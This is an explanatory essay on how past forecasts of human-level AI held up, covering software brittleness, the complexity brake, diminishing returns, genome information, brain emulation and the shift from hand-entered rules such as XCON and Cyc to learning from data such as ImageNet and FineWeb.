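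Kurzweil's main plan was for engineers to copy the brain's methods, region by region. He expected detailed models of its several hundred regions within thirty years. His best example was the work of Lloyd Watts, a researcher who had modelled more than a dozen regions involved in hearing. When Watts used the models to process sound before it reached a speech recogniser, the recogniser could pick out one speaker against background noise. Kurzweil argued that the brain's design was small enough to copy because the genome that specifies it is short.

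### How Lanier's and Kurzweil's predictions turned out

Much of what Lanier wrote about hand-written software is still true. He predicted that biologists would build many useful databases that could not exchange data, and that tired researchers would have to move it between them. Direct File had the same trouble with state tax websites a quarter-century later. Old systems also still constrain new ones, and faster processors have not solved either problem.

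However, brittleness turned out to be a property of one way of making software. A language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text, can usually answer a question with three spelling mistakes, though no programmer listed the mistakes in advance. But a trained system such as a language model may give a fluent wrong answer where an old program would have stopped with an error message, and the wrong answer can be harder to notice.

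Lanier's claim about layers has held up worst. Developers did run neural networks on Linux, and the networks grew with the available compute. The operating system changed only gradually, while the networks went from sorting handwritten postcodes to holding conversations and writing programs. A fast layer changed a great deal after all, because training can give the same few thousand lines of code completely different abilities, whereas a programmer has to write each new ability of an applet separately.

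He was also wrong about the helpdesks. More than 25 years later, only a small share of the world's workers maintain computers. He also predicted that, if the last half-century of software was a guide to the next, computers would not become "semi-autonomous, superintelligent, virtuoso engineers". AI agents now write, test and repair programs with some independence, so the past was a poor guide to at least the "semi-autonomous" part.

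Lanier might answer that deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, was the sort of unforeseen achievement he had said would be necessary. That is partly fair, since making such networks work took many new ideas. But Moravec had predicted in 1998 that learning would matter more as computers became more powerful, and Kurzweil had named neural networks as the way around brittleness in 2001. Lanier knew about the approach but expected little from it.

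In books published in 1999 and 2005, Kurzweil predicted human-level machine intelligence by 2029, which is still three years away. He chose the right general method but overestimated the importance of copying the brain. Engineers did not build today's language models from detailed models of several hundred brain regions, and nobody has a complete set of those. Kurzweil had said that copying the brain wasn't the only route, so the failure of that plan does not refute his prediction.

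### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves moved the argument from programming to science. In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), they argued that nobody could write the necessary software without a deep scientific understanding of human thought. They thought this understanding would become harder to extend as it grew, because the more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to describe it and the more complicated their theories become. They called this the complexity brake. They added that important discoveries arrive irregularly and sometimes force researchers to reconsider questions they thought were settled, so progress in brain science is unlikely to follow a smooth exponential curve.

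Allen and Greaves also considered other routes. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, lists three in *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, its step-by-step summary of their article: understanding the brain, duplicating one, or building something equivalent from scratch. Duplicating a brain would require knowing how each part behaves, as well as a good scan. Allen and Greaves thought that AI research was far from building an equivalent from scratch and that the same brake would slow it down. AI Impacts objected that these claims about speed had too little support. Progress could be slow and still lead to success by 2045, so ruling that out would require some measure of how far brain science and AI had come and how fast they were moving.

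Critics also attacked the premise that understanding has to come first. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replied that people can scan and simulate systems they do not understand. Kurzweil had granted in Edge's *The Singularity* that the software was more controversial than the hardware, but answered that the brain is very complex but not infinitely so, and that knowledge of it was growing exponentially too. He therefore accepted that engineers need to understand the brain and disputed only how long it would take.

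The premise failed in a way that neither Cannon nor Kurzweil had described here. A complexity brake may well slow brain science, but developers trained language models on human writing without first completing a theory of human thought. They still cannot fully explain how the models produce their answers.

*Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule*, an online discussion of the article, mentions an example Allen used in 2011: AI at the time could not infer that a tightrope walker would have excellent balance. One commenter suspected that by the time AI could do this, strong AI, meaning a machine with the full range of human intelligence, would probably not be far off. Language models have been able to make such inferences for years, without anyone having to enter a fact about tightropes or write a rule connecting them with balance.

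### Naam's argument from diminishing returns

Ramez Naam, a science fiction writer, asked whether AI could speed up its own improvement once it existed. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, Naam (2014) compared designing a mind with simulating molecules. Computing power per dollar had increased trillions of times over since computational chemistry began in the 1950s, yet the field remained hard because the computation required grows much faster than the number of particles. Even the fastest approximate methods take time proportional to *N*², where *N* is the size of the problem.

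Naam then supposed that designing intelligence is also an *N*² problem. A team with intelligence 1 builds an AI with intelligence 2, which has a difficulty of 2², or 4. The AI can do twice as much design work as the team, so it can handle a difficulty of 8 and build a successor with intelligence √8, or about 2.83, which is roughly 40 per cent better. That successor can handle a difficulty of 4 × 2.83, or 11.3, and builds an AI with intelligence 3.36, a gain of 19 per cent. The gains keep shrinking, and intelligence never passes 4, twice the level of the first AI.

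The original post was more pessimistic. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, a critical essay on the website of the writer Gwern Branwen, quotes it as saying that the AI could design a successor only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. This follows if a mind with an intelligence of 2 can build a mind with an intelligence of only √2, or about 1.41. But by that rule the original team could not have built anything more intelligent than itself, which contradicts the starting assumption. The later version removes the contradiction.

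A more serious weakness is that the example gives every generation the same time and equipment. *Complexity no Bar to AI* objects that a capable AI could obtain more computers, work for longer or run more copies of itself. If each AI has twice the resources of its designer, the first can manage a difficulty of 4 × 2 × 2, or 16, and builds a mind with an intelligence of 4. With four times the original resources, that mind can manage 4 × 4 × 4, or 64, and builds one with an intelligence of 8. Intelligence then doubles with each generation, even though designing it is as hard as Naam supposed.

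The result also depends on the exponent, which Naam took from chemistry by analogy. In a follow-up post, he considered exponential difficulty, where each extra unit of intelligence might double the work. Doubling the resources would then add only about one unit per generation. Neither Naam nor his critics had measurements showing which rule applies to the design of minds.

Problems that look hopeless in theory can also be manageable in practice. *Complexity no Bar to AI* gives the example of finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities, where the known exact methods can take exponentially long in the worst case. People have still found the best route for 85,900 cities, and a route within 0.05 per cent of the best possible for 1.9 million. Protein folding, which Naam had listed among the hard problems, also proved more manageable than it looked. The AI system AlphaFold 2 learned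 from proteins of known shape to predict the shapes of many others, usually without needing the exact physics.

Naam was also wrong about incentives. He expected very little work on strong AI because he thought no company would profit from a car or a search engine with its own opinions. Several of the largest technology companies now openly pursue human-level AI, though they generally aim for ability and not sentience, which Naam had treated as part of the same goal. He did foresee a large demand for an AI secretary that could carry out complex instructions.

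Naam's comparison with Intel has lasted better than the formula. He observed that Intel used tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors, then used those processors to design the next ones. This feedback from better tools sustained exponential growth for decades, but the time needed for each doubling stayed roughly constant, much as in the example where resources double with each generation.

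## How much design does a living thing contain, and what did it cost to find?

Kurzweil's plan to copy the brain relied on the claim that the brain's design might be no longer than an ordinary computer program. He drew this conclusion because the genome, the full set of DNA a person inherits, directs the brain's growth but holds far less information than the brain's wiring. Even if he is right, the length of a design doesn't show how hard it is to find.

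### The information in the human genome

DNA is a chain of chemical units called bases, which come in four types. Each base takes 2 bits to specify, because two yes-or-no answers can distinguish four possibilities. The human genome has about 3.1 billion bases, so it holds at most 6.2 billion bits, or about 775 megabytes. Genome files are often larger. The file used in *The KoLMogorov Test* (2025), a test of how well AI models compress data, takes up 3.1 gigabytes because it stores each base as a whole byte, or 8 bits.

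In *One Half an Argument*, his reply to Lanier on Edge, Kurzweil estimated that the genome contains only 23 million bytes of useful information, less than Microsoft Word. By 2010 he had raised the estimate to 50 million bytes. He assigned half of these to the brain and equated that half with a million lines of code. He thought the rest of the genome was repetition. One sequence, called Alu, occurs hundreds of thousands of times, and a compression program could store it once and list where it appears.

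Kurzweil described this as lossless compression, meaning a computer could rebuild the original exactly. *JARVIS3* (Sousa, Pinho and Pratas, 2024) compressed a complete human genome to about 539 megabytes, the best result up to then on a public benchmark. That saves roughly 30 per cent, but the result is still more than ten times Kurzweil's 50 megabytes. Repeated sequences save less space than he assumed because the copies have picked up different mutations over millions of years, and a lossless compressor has to record every difference.

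A better compressor may exist, since no general procedure can find the shortest description of every sequence. But researchers have written more than forty specialised DNA compressors since 1993, and JARVIS3 beat the previous record by only about 4 megabytes, so another tenfold reduction seems very unlikely.

Kurzweil's 50 megabytes looks better as an estimate of how much of the genome matters. Rands, Meader and colleagues compared the genomes of humans and other mammals in *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained* (2014). Mutations insert and delete letters at random. These changes pile up in DNA that does nothing, but in DNA that an animal needs, they tend to harm their carriers and so disappear. The team estimated that 8.2 per cent of the human genome, with a range of 7.1 to 9.2, lies in stretches with fewer insertions and deletions than chance would leave. At 2 bits a letter, that is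 about 64 megabytes, with a range of 55 to 72.

This number depends on what counts as useful. Earlier studies that also looked for signs of selection gave estimates of 3 to 15 per cent of the genome, or 23 to 116 megabytes. ENCODE, a project that catalogued biochemical activity in DNA, labelled about 80 per cent functional, which would be 620 megabytes. However, a cell can copy or bind a stretch of DNA without benefiting, so the lower estimates are probably closer to the amount of design. They could still be too high, because some bases in useful DNA can change without doing harm and therefore carry less than 2 bits.

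### Kurzweil versus Myers

In *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain* (2010), the biologist PZ Myers rejected the whole calculation. He argued that the genome is only the data, which consists of molecular tools and rules for when to use them. In his view, the program is the development of the organism, in which the brain takes shape as billions of cells respond to each other and to their surroundings. One of his examples was RHEB, a protein active in the brain. It has 184 amino acids, so 552 bases, or 138 bytes, are enough to encode it. Biologists could not work out what RHEB does from those bytes and had to find out by experiment, changing one protein and measuring the effect on others.

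Kurzweil answered that he had never proposed to work out the brain from the genome, and that engineers would study the brain itself. He said the genome mattered only because it limited how much information the brain could contain before it interacted with its environment.

In a second post, *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, Myers denied any such limit. He argued that if a small amount of information starts a process and later interactions keep adding more, the result can't be judged by measuring the start. Nobody would count the transistors in an Intel processor and conclude that Microsoft Word must be simple. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* mostly sided with Myers, arguing that no brain exists before it interacts with an environment. The parts of the brain that handle vision, for instance, need input from the eyes to organise themselves.

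The two men were partly talking past each other, and a standard idea from computer science helps to separate their claims. The *description length* of a thing is the size of the shortest set of instructions that produces it, for a stated machine that reads them. *The complexity landscape of viral genomes* gives the usual definition:

*K*(*x*) = the length of the shortest program *p* for which *U*(*p*) = *x*

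Here *x* is the thing to produce and *U* is the machine. A different machine may need a longer program, but the extra length is at most that of the instructions for simulating *U*. That difference is small between two ordinary computers, but it could be enormous between a computer and a fertilised egg.

The size of a compressed genome depends on what the decompressing computer already has. Silva, Pratas and Pinho (2020), in *Efficient DNA sequence compression with neural networks*, needed 561 megabytes for a human genome on its own. They note that about 4 megabytes can be enough if the computer already has another human genome, because the file then only has to list the differences.

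Kurzweil was right that a process cannot add to description length just by being complicated. Only chance or outside influences can add to it. If development followed exactly from the genome, the egg and the laws of chemistry, those three together would completely describe the newborn brain, however many interactions took place along the way.

Chance and experience both shape the brain. Myers pointed out that each pyramidal cell, a common type of neuron, is unique, and that the genome doesn't specify the differences. An engineer can probably ignore the details of differences that come from chance, since identical twins both get working brains despite random differences in their development. But the engineer has to supply the experience that produces the other differences. The comparison with Word fits an adult's knowledge well, because most of that is acquired after birth. It is weaker against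 Kurzweil's actual claim, which was about the design a baby starts with.

Myers was also right that the genome is not the whole description. It needs a living cell inside a mother to carry it out, and a programmer has no equivalent. Nobody knows how many megabytes it would take to describe the egg. So Kurzweil's million lines of code do not follow from 25 million bytes of DNA. An engineer could keep the short description and simulate the chemistry of billions of cells, but this would take an enormous amount of computing power. The engineer could instead write a different program that does the same job, but the genome puts no limit on how long that program would be.

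### Rules for growing a brain

In *A critique of pure learning*, the neuroscientist Zador (2019) calculated that the genome is far too small to store a list of the brain's connections. He assumed 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each. Specifying which of the 100 billion neurons a connection targets takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits. All 100 trillion connections would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, or about 460 terabytes, which is roughly 600,000 times what the genome can hold.

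A small animal's genome is large enough to list every connection between its neurons. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a full table of which neuron connects to which would take about 90,000 bits, and its genome can hold 200 million.

Large brains must therefore grow from rules. The short rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can wire up a grid of any size. Other rules use molecules on the surface of cells as markers, so that a growing nerve fibre attaches only where it meets the right one. Zador calls the gap between the small genome and the large brain the *genomic bottleneck*. He argued that it helps animals, because rules short enough to fit in the genome tend to be general. He mentioned a lungfish with a genome more than 40 times the size of ours as evidence that the limit is no accident. This evidence is weak, since a large genome can consist mostly of repeated sequences.

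The rules have to encode a lot of knowledge, because a repeating grid would not be enough to produce animals' innate behaviors. Spiders are born ready to hunt, and a colt can walk within hours of birth. Some species of deer mice dig long, complex burrows, while others dig simple ones. A mouse raised by a foster mother of another species still digs like its biological parents.

Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested whether short rules can produce a network with specific skills. Their first task was to recognise handwritten digits. The network that did the recognising had 636,010 adjustable numbers, mostly the strengths of connections between its units. The team gave each unit a label of ten binary digits. A second, much smaller network played the part of the genome: it received the labels of two units and returned the strength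 of the connection between them. The team then repeated three steps 500 times:

1. Train the large network on 10,000 images of digits.
2. Train the small network to predict the large network's connection strengths from the labels.
3. Replace the large network's strengths with those predictions.

At the end they discarded the large network, rebuilt it from the small one and tested it on new images without further training. They did the same with small colour photographs of things such as cats and aeroplanes. Both tasks have ten categories, so random guessing gets 10 per cent right.

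| Task | Compression | Correct when rebuilt, before more training | Correct for an ordinary trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Colour photographs | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

When the team shuffled the digit network's rebuilt connections, its score fell to chance, so the small network had stored a pattern of wiring, not just a suitable mix of strong and weak connections. Performance on the video game BeamRider stayed excellent up to about 3,500-fold compression.

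Compression also changed how a simulated cheetah learned to run. With ordinary training, the cheetah often moved in odd ways, such as sliding along on its back. It ran normally when controlled by networks rebuilt after 4.9-fold compression, and these networks adapted faster than an uncompressed one when the team raised gravity by half.

Other results were less encouraging. A network rebuilt from the digit "genome" learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than one that started from nothing, as though it first had to unlearn the digits. On the photographs, compression made the network perform better at the start but did not make it learn faster afterwards. The compression was also far below the 600,000-fold gap in Zador's estimate, and the simpler method of deleting weak connections can often remove 90 per cent of a network with little loss of performance. The experiment therefore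 supports part of the argument about brains, by showing that short rules can encode specific skills in small networks, but it does not show that they can do so at the scale of a brain. A follow-up, *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026), applied the method to networks built from separate modules whose signals loop back. The advantage over direct training grew as the tasks became harder and the modules larger.

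Zador also drew the bolder conclusion that only a machine structured much like a brain could match human abilities. He wrote that neural networks could not approach a four-year-old in language or reasoning. Language models have since surpassed that level without a brain-like wiring plan.

### Short designs and long searches

The small digit network had only 1,973 adjustable numbers, but finding it took 5 million image showings, from 500 rounds of 10,000 images each. An ordinary network reached 98 per cent after about 20 passes through 60,000 images, or 1.2 million showings. Finding the small network therefore took about four times as many showings, not counting the work of training it.

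*Search cost* is the trials, time or computation needed to find a working design, however short its description. A bank card's PIN is four digits long, but a thief may need 10,000 attempts to guess it. *The Genomic Code* (2024) similarly describes heredity as a process in which natural selection did the encoding over countless generations and each new individual only has to decode the result.

The length of a sequence alone is a poor guide to how much search it took to find. There are 2 to the power of 512 million possible sequences of 64 megabytes, and no process could try more than a tiny fraction of them. Natural selection didn't need to try more, because it keeps partial successes and builds on them. The amount of search it needs depends on how often a small change to a working animal produces a better one.

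Lanier thought such changes were rare enough to make any large evolutionary change slow, and he suggested that nature therefore has its own software crisis. A living thing is a vast system in which everything affects everything else, so finding a new arrangement that survives takes a long time.

Kurzweil replied that evolution speeds up. The first steps took billions of years, the main body plans tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* only hundreds of thousands. But these steps differ greatly in size. Zador notes that the human brain seems to use no basic principle that a mouse's brain lacks, so the last step mostly enlarged and rearranged something that already worked. The acceleration is real, but it comes from reusing old designs and doesn't show that new ones had become easy to find.

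The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra tried to put a number on the search. The estimate, which forms one part of her "biological anchors" forecast of AI, multiplies the time since the first neurons by the computation that all animals' nervous systems performed in each second:

10¹⁶ seconds × 10²⁵ FLOP per second = 10⁴¹ FLOP

Cotra treated this as an upper bound on what engineers might need and gave it a weight of only 10 per cent in her final average. The bound is 100 trillion times the computation in a training run of 10²⁷ operations. If the performance per dollar of chips kept doubling every 1.7 years, the rate Epoch AI measures, developers with a constant budget would need almost 80 years to reach it. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, they would need 20 years. According to the forum LessWrong, Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier reached a similar result, that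 matching evolution's computation would take more than a century of Moore's law.

The estimate relies on some doubtful assumptions, such as counting only what happens inside nervous systems. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objected that anyone who wanted to rerun evolution would also have to simulate the world in which animals evolved. That could push the figure far above 10⁴¹. One reply in the online discussion was that the simulated world might not need much detail, because an AI might learn enough from playing fairly simple games for an extremely long time.

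The estimate also assumes that engineers would search about as efficiently as natural selection, and they can probably do much better. Selection acts only on differences in how many offspring animals leave, whereas engineers training a neural network calculate from each error which way to adjust every connection. Language models have gained many human abilities with a tiny fraction of 10⁴¹ operations. But they benefited from the earlier search, because they learned from text written by people, whose brains it produced.

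*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, by Shulman and Bostrom, raises a deeper problem with arguing that engineers should be able to produce human intelligence because blind evolution did. Anyone who makes this argument must live on a planet where intelligence evolved, even if that happens on only one planet in a billion billion. We therefore can't judge the odds from our own existence, just as a lottery winner can't judge them from having won. Cotra's 10⁴¹ covers the search on one planet and leaves out any others where a similar search failed.

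Other clever animals provide a little evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve. Octopuses, crows and elephants became intelligent largely independently, after their lines split from a common ancestor that was perhaps something like a flatworm. Observers could exist without clever octopuses, so the fact that we are here to observe them doesn't directly explain why they evolved. Shulman's slides on the question list three ways to read this evidence. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve once there are nervous systems. The step from crow or chimpanzee to human may be the hard one. Or the flatworm-like ancestor may itself have been the lucky development, with a nervous system that happened to be easy to extend. If the last reading is right, engineers might still struggle, because they would have to find that starting point themselves.

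### A bacterium and an operating system

Engineers and natural selection also produce different kinds of design. In *Comparing genomes to computer operating systems*, Yan, Fang and colleagues (2010) compared the bacterium *E. coli* with Linux. They mapped which of the bacterium's genes switch other genes on or off, and which of Linux's functions, the small routines that make up the program, call which others. They then sorted the parts of both into three layers. "Master regulators" control other parts and are not controlled themselves, "middle managers" control other parts and are also controlled, and "workhorses" control nothing.

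Both networks are hierarchies, but with opposite shapes. *Linux Versus E. coli* (Zimmer, 2010) reported that fewer than 5 per cent of the genes in *E. coli* are in the two upper layers, and that these genes control a broad base of workhorses. In Linux, more than 80 per cent of the 12,391 functions are in the upper layers, and they share a small number of workhorses.

This difference arises because programmers reuse existing routines instead of writing new ones, so groups of functions with different jobs rely on the same parts. Four in five such groups overlap in Linux, compared with one in twenty in *E. coli*, where only one or a few controllers usually regulate each workhorse gene.

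Sharing makes a system fragile, because a mistake in a shared routine affects everything that uses it. Programmers can cope with this by rewriting the routine, testing it and correcting the parts that depend on it, and they have heavily rewritten many of Linux's oldest functions. Mutations are random, so a change to a widely shared gene is unlikely to come with the matching changes it needs elsewhere, and it is likely to kill the cell. *Scientists Explain Why Computers Crash But We Don't* (2010), Yale University's account of the research, quotes the senior scientist, Mark Gerstein, explaining the difference this way.

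The oldest genes in *E. coli* mostly do basic work in the cell and have hardly changed, while newer genes control them in new ways. Something similar seems to have happened in mammals. Rands and colleagues estimated that half of the functional DNA that doesn't code for proteins has turned over in about 130 million years, whereas the same turnover in protein-coding DNA would take more than a billion.

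The software brittleness that Lanier complains about therefore comes partly from reusing parts, which saves design effort. Copying the bacterium's approach would make programs sturdier, but programmers would have many more parts to write.

The comparison covers only one bacterium and one program, so it may not generalize. Zimmer notes that a typical human gene has many switches, so a map of our own gene network might look more like Linux. Results also depend on which parts researchers compare. *Evolution in the Debian GNU/Linux software network* looked at whole software packages instead of single functions, and found that the network of packages, like gene networks, has few links for its size and divides into modules.

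### Copying a finished brain

Someone who copied a working brain could avoid the search. The description would be much longer, at least Zador's 460 terabytes instead of 64 megabytes, but they would only have to measure it, not discover or understand it. Researchers call such a copy a brain emulation, and they call a complete map of an animal's neural connections its connectome.

Biologists published a nearly complete connectome of *C. elegans* in 1986. For decades nobody could reproduce the worm's behaviour from this map, because it showed where the connections were but not how strong they were or whether each one excited or inhibited the next neuron. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. The project Zador described in 2019, to map every connection in a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual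 cortex, published its results in 2025. The sample contained around 200,000 cells and 500 million connections.

A wiring map can already predict some behaviour. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated the fly's whole brain, treating all neurons as identical simple units and estimating the strength of each link from the number of contacts. When they switched on the neurons that taste sugar, the simulation correctly predicted some of the neurons that make the fly extend its mouthparts to feed. This is impressive for so crude a model, but feeding is a short reflex, and the model left out learning, hormones and most of the chemistry that changes how neurons behave from moment to moment.

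Mapping a human brain is now mainly a problem of measurement. A list of its connections would fit on about two dozen large disks, but the images needed to make that list would take up far more space. Images of the mouse sample alone took up more than 1,000 terabytes, and a human brain has over a million times the volume of that sample.

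## Did machine learning remove the work of structuring knowledge?

A colt can walk soon after birth because it inherits an ability that evolved through natural selection. Early AI programs inherited no knowledge, so their builders interviewed experts and typed in what they said. Most AI systems now learn from data instead, but people still have to write, sort, label or check that data.

### Expert systems and their rules

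An expert system stores a specialist's knowledge as rules of the form "if these conditions hold, then do this". A separate part of the program, the inference engine, applies the rules that match the case, then repeats the process with the new facts.

One of the most successful expert systems was XCON, which the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) began using in 1980. Customers ordered a DEC machine as a list of separate parts, typically about 90, down to the cables. XCON checked that the list was complete and worked out how the parts fitted together. For example, a rule might add a controller if an order included a disk drive and every controller was full. The extra controller might then need a bigger cabinet, which would trigger another rule. By 1986 XCON had processed about 80,000 orders and was saving DEC an estimated 25 million dollars a year.

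Writing an inference engine was fairly easy, but getting the rules was slow. An engineer sat with a specialist, wrote down some rules, ran the program on real cases, and returned for another session when the specialist disagreed with the results. Specialists often couldn't explain how they reached a decision, and DEC's experts sometimes disagreed with one another. In 1977 Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who had helped to invent expert systems, described getting the rules as the bottleneck in building such systems, and the problem became known as the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Faster computers did not help much, because the interviews took just as long.

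The rules also needed constant upkeep. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway et al., 1987) reports that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules in seven years, and that about half of them changed every year. That is roughly 12 rules every working day, in a program that did one job for one company. XCON still performed well, but it was becoming harder to change, and DEC created a new programming language to rewrite it in.

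Expert systems were also brittle. *Common Sense Reasoning*, an account of a later project, gives the example of a program for diagnosing skin diseases. Its rules are useless on any other subject, and it cannot detect when it is being applied to one. Lenat, who led the later project, liked to say that such a program might diagnose a rusty car with measles.

### Cyc's forecast and what happened

Lenat hoped to solve both problems by giving a computer common sense. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) proposed a huge store of everyday knowledge that any expert system could fall back on. They also expected new knowledge to become easier to enter as the store grew, because someone adding a fact could copy and edit a similar one, and a larger store would contain more close matches.

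Even simple sentences took a lot of work. One encyclopedia article said that grebes, a kind of water bird, have small wings. The team found six possible meanings, including that the wings were short in centimetres or short compared with those of other water birds. The writer meant that grebes have smaller wings for their body size than other water birds do. The team created a separate kind of database field for each meaning. They also had to add what the encyclopedia left out, such as that people run an industrial process because its products are worth more than its ingredients.

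Lenat and colleagues estimated that entering a one-volume encyclopedia would take about 150 person-years. It had about 30,000 articles, most of them one paragraph long, and they assumed that one person could enter a paragraph a day. They planned to finish, or come close, in about ten years. At the time, each article required dozens of new common-sense entries, but they guessed that after a few thousand articles the number would fall to about one new entry for every ten articles.

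Five years into the project, the progress report *Cyc* gave a planned size of about 100 million axioms, or basic statements. By 1995, according to *CYC* (Lenat, 1995), the team had spent 100 person-years and written about a million axioms by hand, including one that people have to be awake to eat. Lenat thought a million would be enough for Cyc to start learning by reading, and expected this to begin around then. But *Cycorp* (MIT Technology Review, 2005) reported that Lenat's company was still adding knowledge and might need another two decades. *Obituary for Cyc* (Liu, 2025) put the final totals at about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and 200 million dollars, and judged that the project had failed.

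In 1986 Lenat estimated that the whole project would take at least 1,000 person-years and probably twice that. The 2,000 person-years of work came close to the larger estimate but did not produce the promised result. The forecast of 150 person-years is not a fair comparison because it covered only a small encyclopedia.

The totals also suggest that entering knowledge never became much easier. The team added about 10,000 axioms per person-year up to 1995 and about 15,000 after that, if Liu's assertions are comparable with Lenat's axioms. Their productivity thus grew perhaps one and a half times while the store grew 30 times as large. This may understate the gain, since Lenat told MIT Technology Review that only about half of the company's funding moved Cyc in the direction it needed to go.

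Lenat considered machine learning and rejected it, because he thought a program could learn only things close to the knowledge it already had. He gave the example of police who arrest demonstrators "because they feared violence" or "because they advocated violence". A reader knows that "they" means the police in the first case and the demonstrators in the second. Lenat argued that statistics about words could not resolve such pronouns. Language models now routinely resolve them correctly without hand-written rules about police.

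### The turn to learning from data

Three Google researchers, Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira, argued in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009) that simple methods with a great deal of data usually beat elaborate methods with less. Google had released word counts from a trillion words of web text, about a million times as much as a standard collection from the 1960s. The text was full of errors and nobody had annotated it, but its size made up for that.

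Halevy, Norvig and Pereira also explained why machine translation had advanced faster than some tasks that look easier. People translate documents every day for their own reasons, so millions of matched pairs of sentences already existed. Hardly anyone labels the parts of speech in a sentence unless a researcher pays for it. They advised researchers to use the data that people already produce instead of hoping for annotated data. Machine translation still relied on human work, which translators had already done for paying clients.

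Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning by trial and error, made a broader claim in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He wrote that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that could use increasing computing power had beaten methods that relied on human knowledge of the subject. His examples included chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each case, researchers built what they knew into their programs, got a quick improvement and then stalled, while others overtook them with large-scale search or learning. He called the lesson bitter because many researchers had hoped their understanding would matter more.

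The roboticist Rodney Brooks (not the Frederick Brooks of *No Silver Bullet*) replied within days. He pointed out that the best image-recognition programs of the time, convolutional networks, had human knowledge built in. They move the same small detectors across the whole picture, so a network that can recognise a cat on the left can also recognise it on the right. Without that design, a network would have to learn to recognise the cat separately in each position, which would take far more computing.

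Google researchers tested something close to this in 2020 with the vision transformer, which has much less built-in knowledge about pictures than convolutional networks do. It did slightly worse than comparable convolutional networks when trained on about 1.3 million images, but better when trained on 300 million. The built-in design did save data and computing power, as Brooks said, and developers with plenty of both could do without it, as Sutton would have predicted. But the vision transformer was also a human design, and it needed over 200 times as many labelled images to outperform the convolutional networks.

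Language models fit the lesson less well than people often assume. Sutton said in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that these models use massive computation but are also a way of putting in a lot of human knowledge. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models eventually. In his view, training on human writing may be one more case of researchers building in what people know.

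### ImageNet and the work around the model

The best-known example of large-scale labelling is ImageNet, a collection of photographs that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and colleagues began in 2007. Li first thought of paying students 10 dollars an hour to find and sort the pictures, but worked out that this would take about 90 years. Her team instead downloaded candidate pictures automatically and hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. About 49,000 people in 167 countries helped produce more than 14 million labelled images in about 22,000 categories.

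A worker saw a definition and a set of pictures, and clicked on the pictures that matched. Several workers voted on each picture. Almost anyone can recognize a cat, but workers often disagreed about whether a cat was a Burmese, so the team collected more votes for categories like Burmese. The list of categories came from WordNet, a dictionary-like database that researchers at Princeton had been building by hand since 1985.

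Labelling pictures avoids the hardest part of building an expert system, because workers only have to recognise a cat, not explain how they do it. The labels are also independent, whereas a new rule in XCON could interfere with old ones. Twice as many pictures therefore take about twice as much work, and thousands of people can share it without speaking to each other.

In 2012 three researchers in Toronto trained a neural network, later called AlexNet, on 1.2 million ImageNet pictures. Training took five or six days on two graphics cards made for video games. The correct label was missing from the network's five best guesses 15.3 per cent of the time, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up in that year's competition. The cards were cheap, and the training took far less time than the years Li's team had spent on the pictures. But the pictures would have been much less useful without fast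 cards, so the result is weak evidence about which input mattered more.

Companies that put learned models into products found that they also had to build and run the software around them. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), D. Sculley and colleagues at Google described the learning code as a small part of such a system, surrounded by much larger parts that collect and check data, manage machines, serve results and watch for faults. They wrote that a mature system might be at most 5 per cent learning code and at least 95 per cent "glue code", which connects the learning code to everything else.

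They also found that learned systems have some of the same problems as XCON. A model mixes its inputs, so a change to one can alter how it uses all the others. If another team corrects a fault in the data it supplies, the model's predictions may get worse because it had learned to compensate for the fault. Ordinary programming tools can show which code depends on which, but few tools at the time did the same for data.

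### How people prepare data for a language model

A language model first learns to predict the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, in a huge amount of text. The right answer is whichever token actually comes next, so nobody has to label the text. Developers still have to choose which text to use, because raw web pages include menus, spam and many duplicates.

FineWeb, a public collection of web text from the company Hugging Face, shows how developers choose training text. Hugging Face started with 96 snapshots of the web, removed junk and repetition, and kept 15 trillion tokens. It trained more than 70 small models to find out which filters helped. It then wrote short instructions for grading how educational a page is, from 0 to 5. A language model graded about 460,000 pages, and a program that needed much less computing power was trained to imitate those grades and graded the rest.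 Keeping only pages that scored 3 or more left 1.3 trillion tokens. A small model trained on these pages scored 57 per cent on a test of school science questions, against 46 per cent for one trained on the same amount of FineWeb text that had not been selected by grade.

In that project, computers did nearly all of the sorting. People made a few decisions, such as what counts as educational, and the computers applied them billions of times, whereas Lenat's team had to make a new decision for nearly every sentence.

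After this first stage, a model can continue a text but often doesn't do what a user asks. In 2022 OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to about 13,000 requests and to rank the model's own answers to about 33,000 others. People preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many adjustable numbers, so a modest amount of skilled work replaced a great deal of compute.

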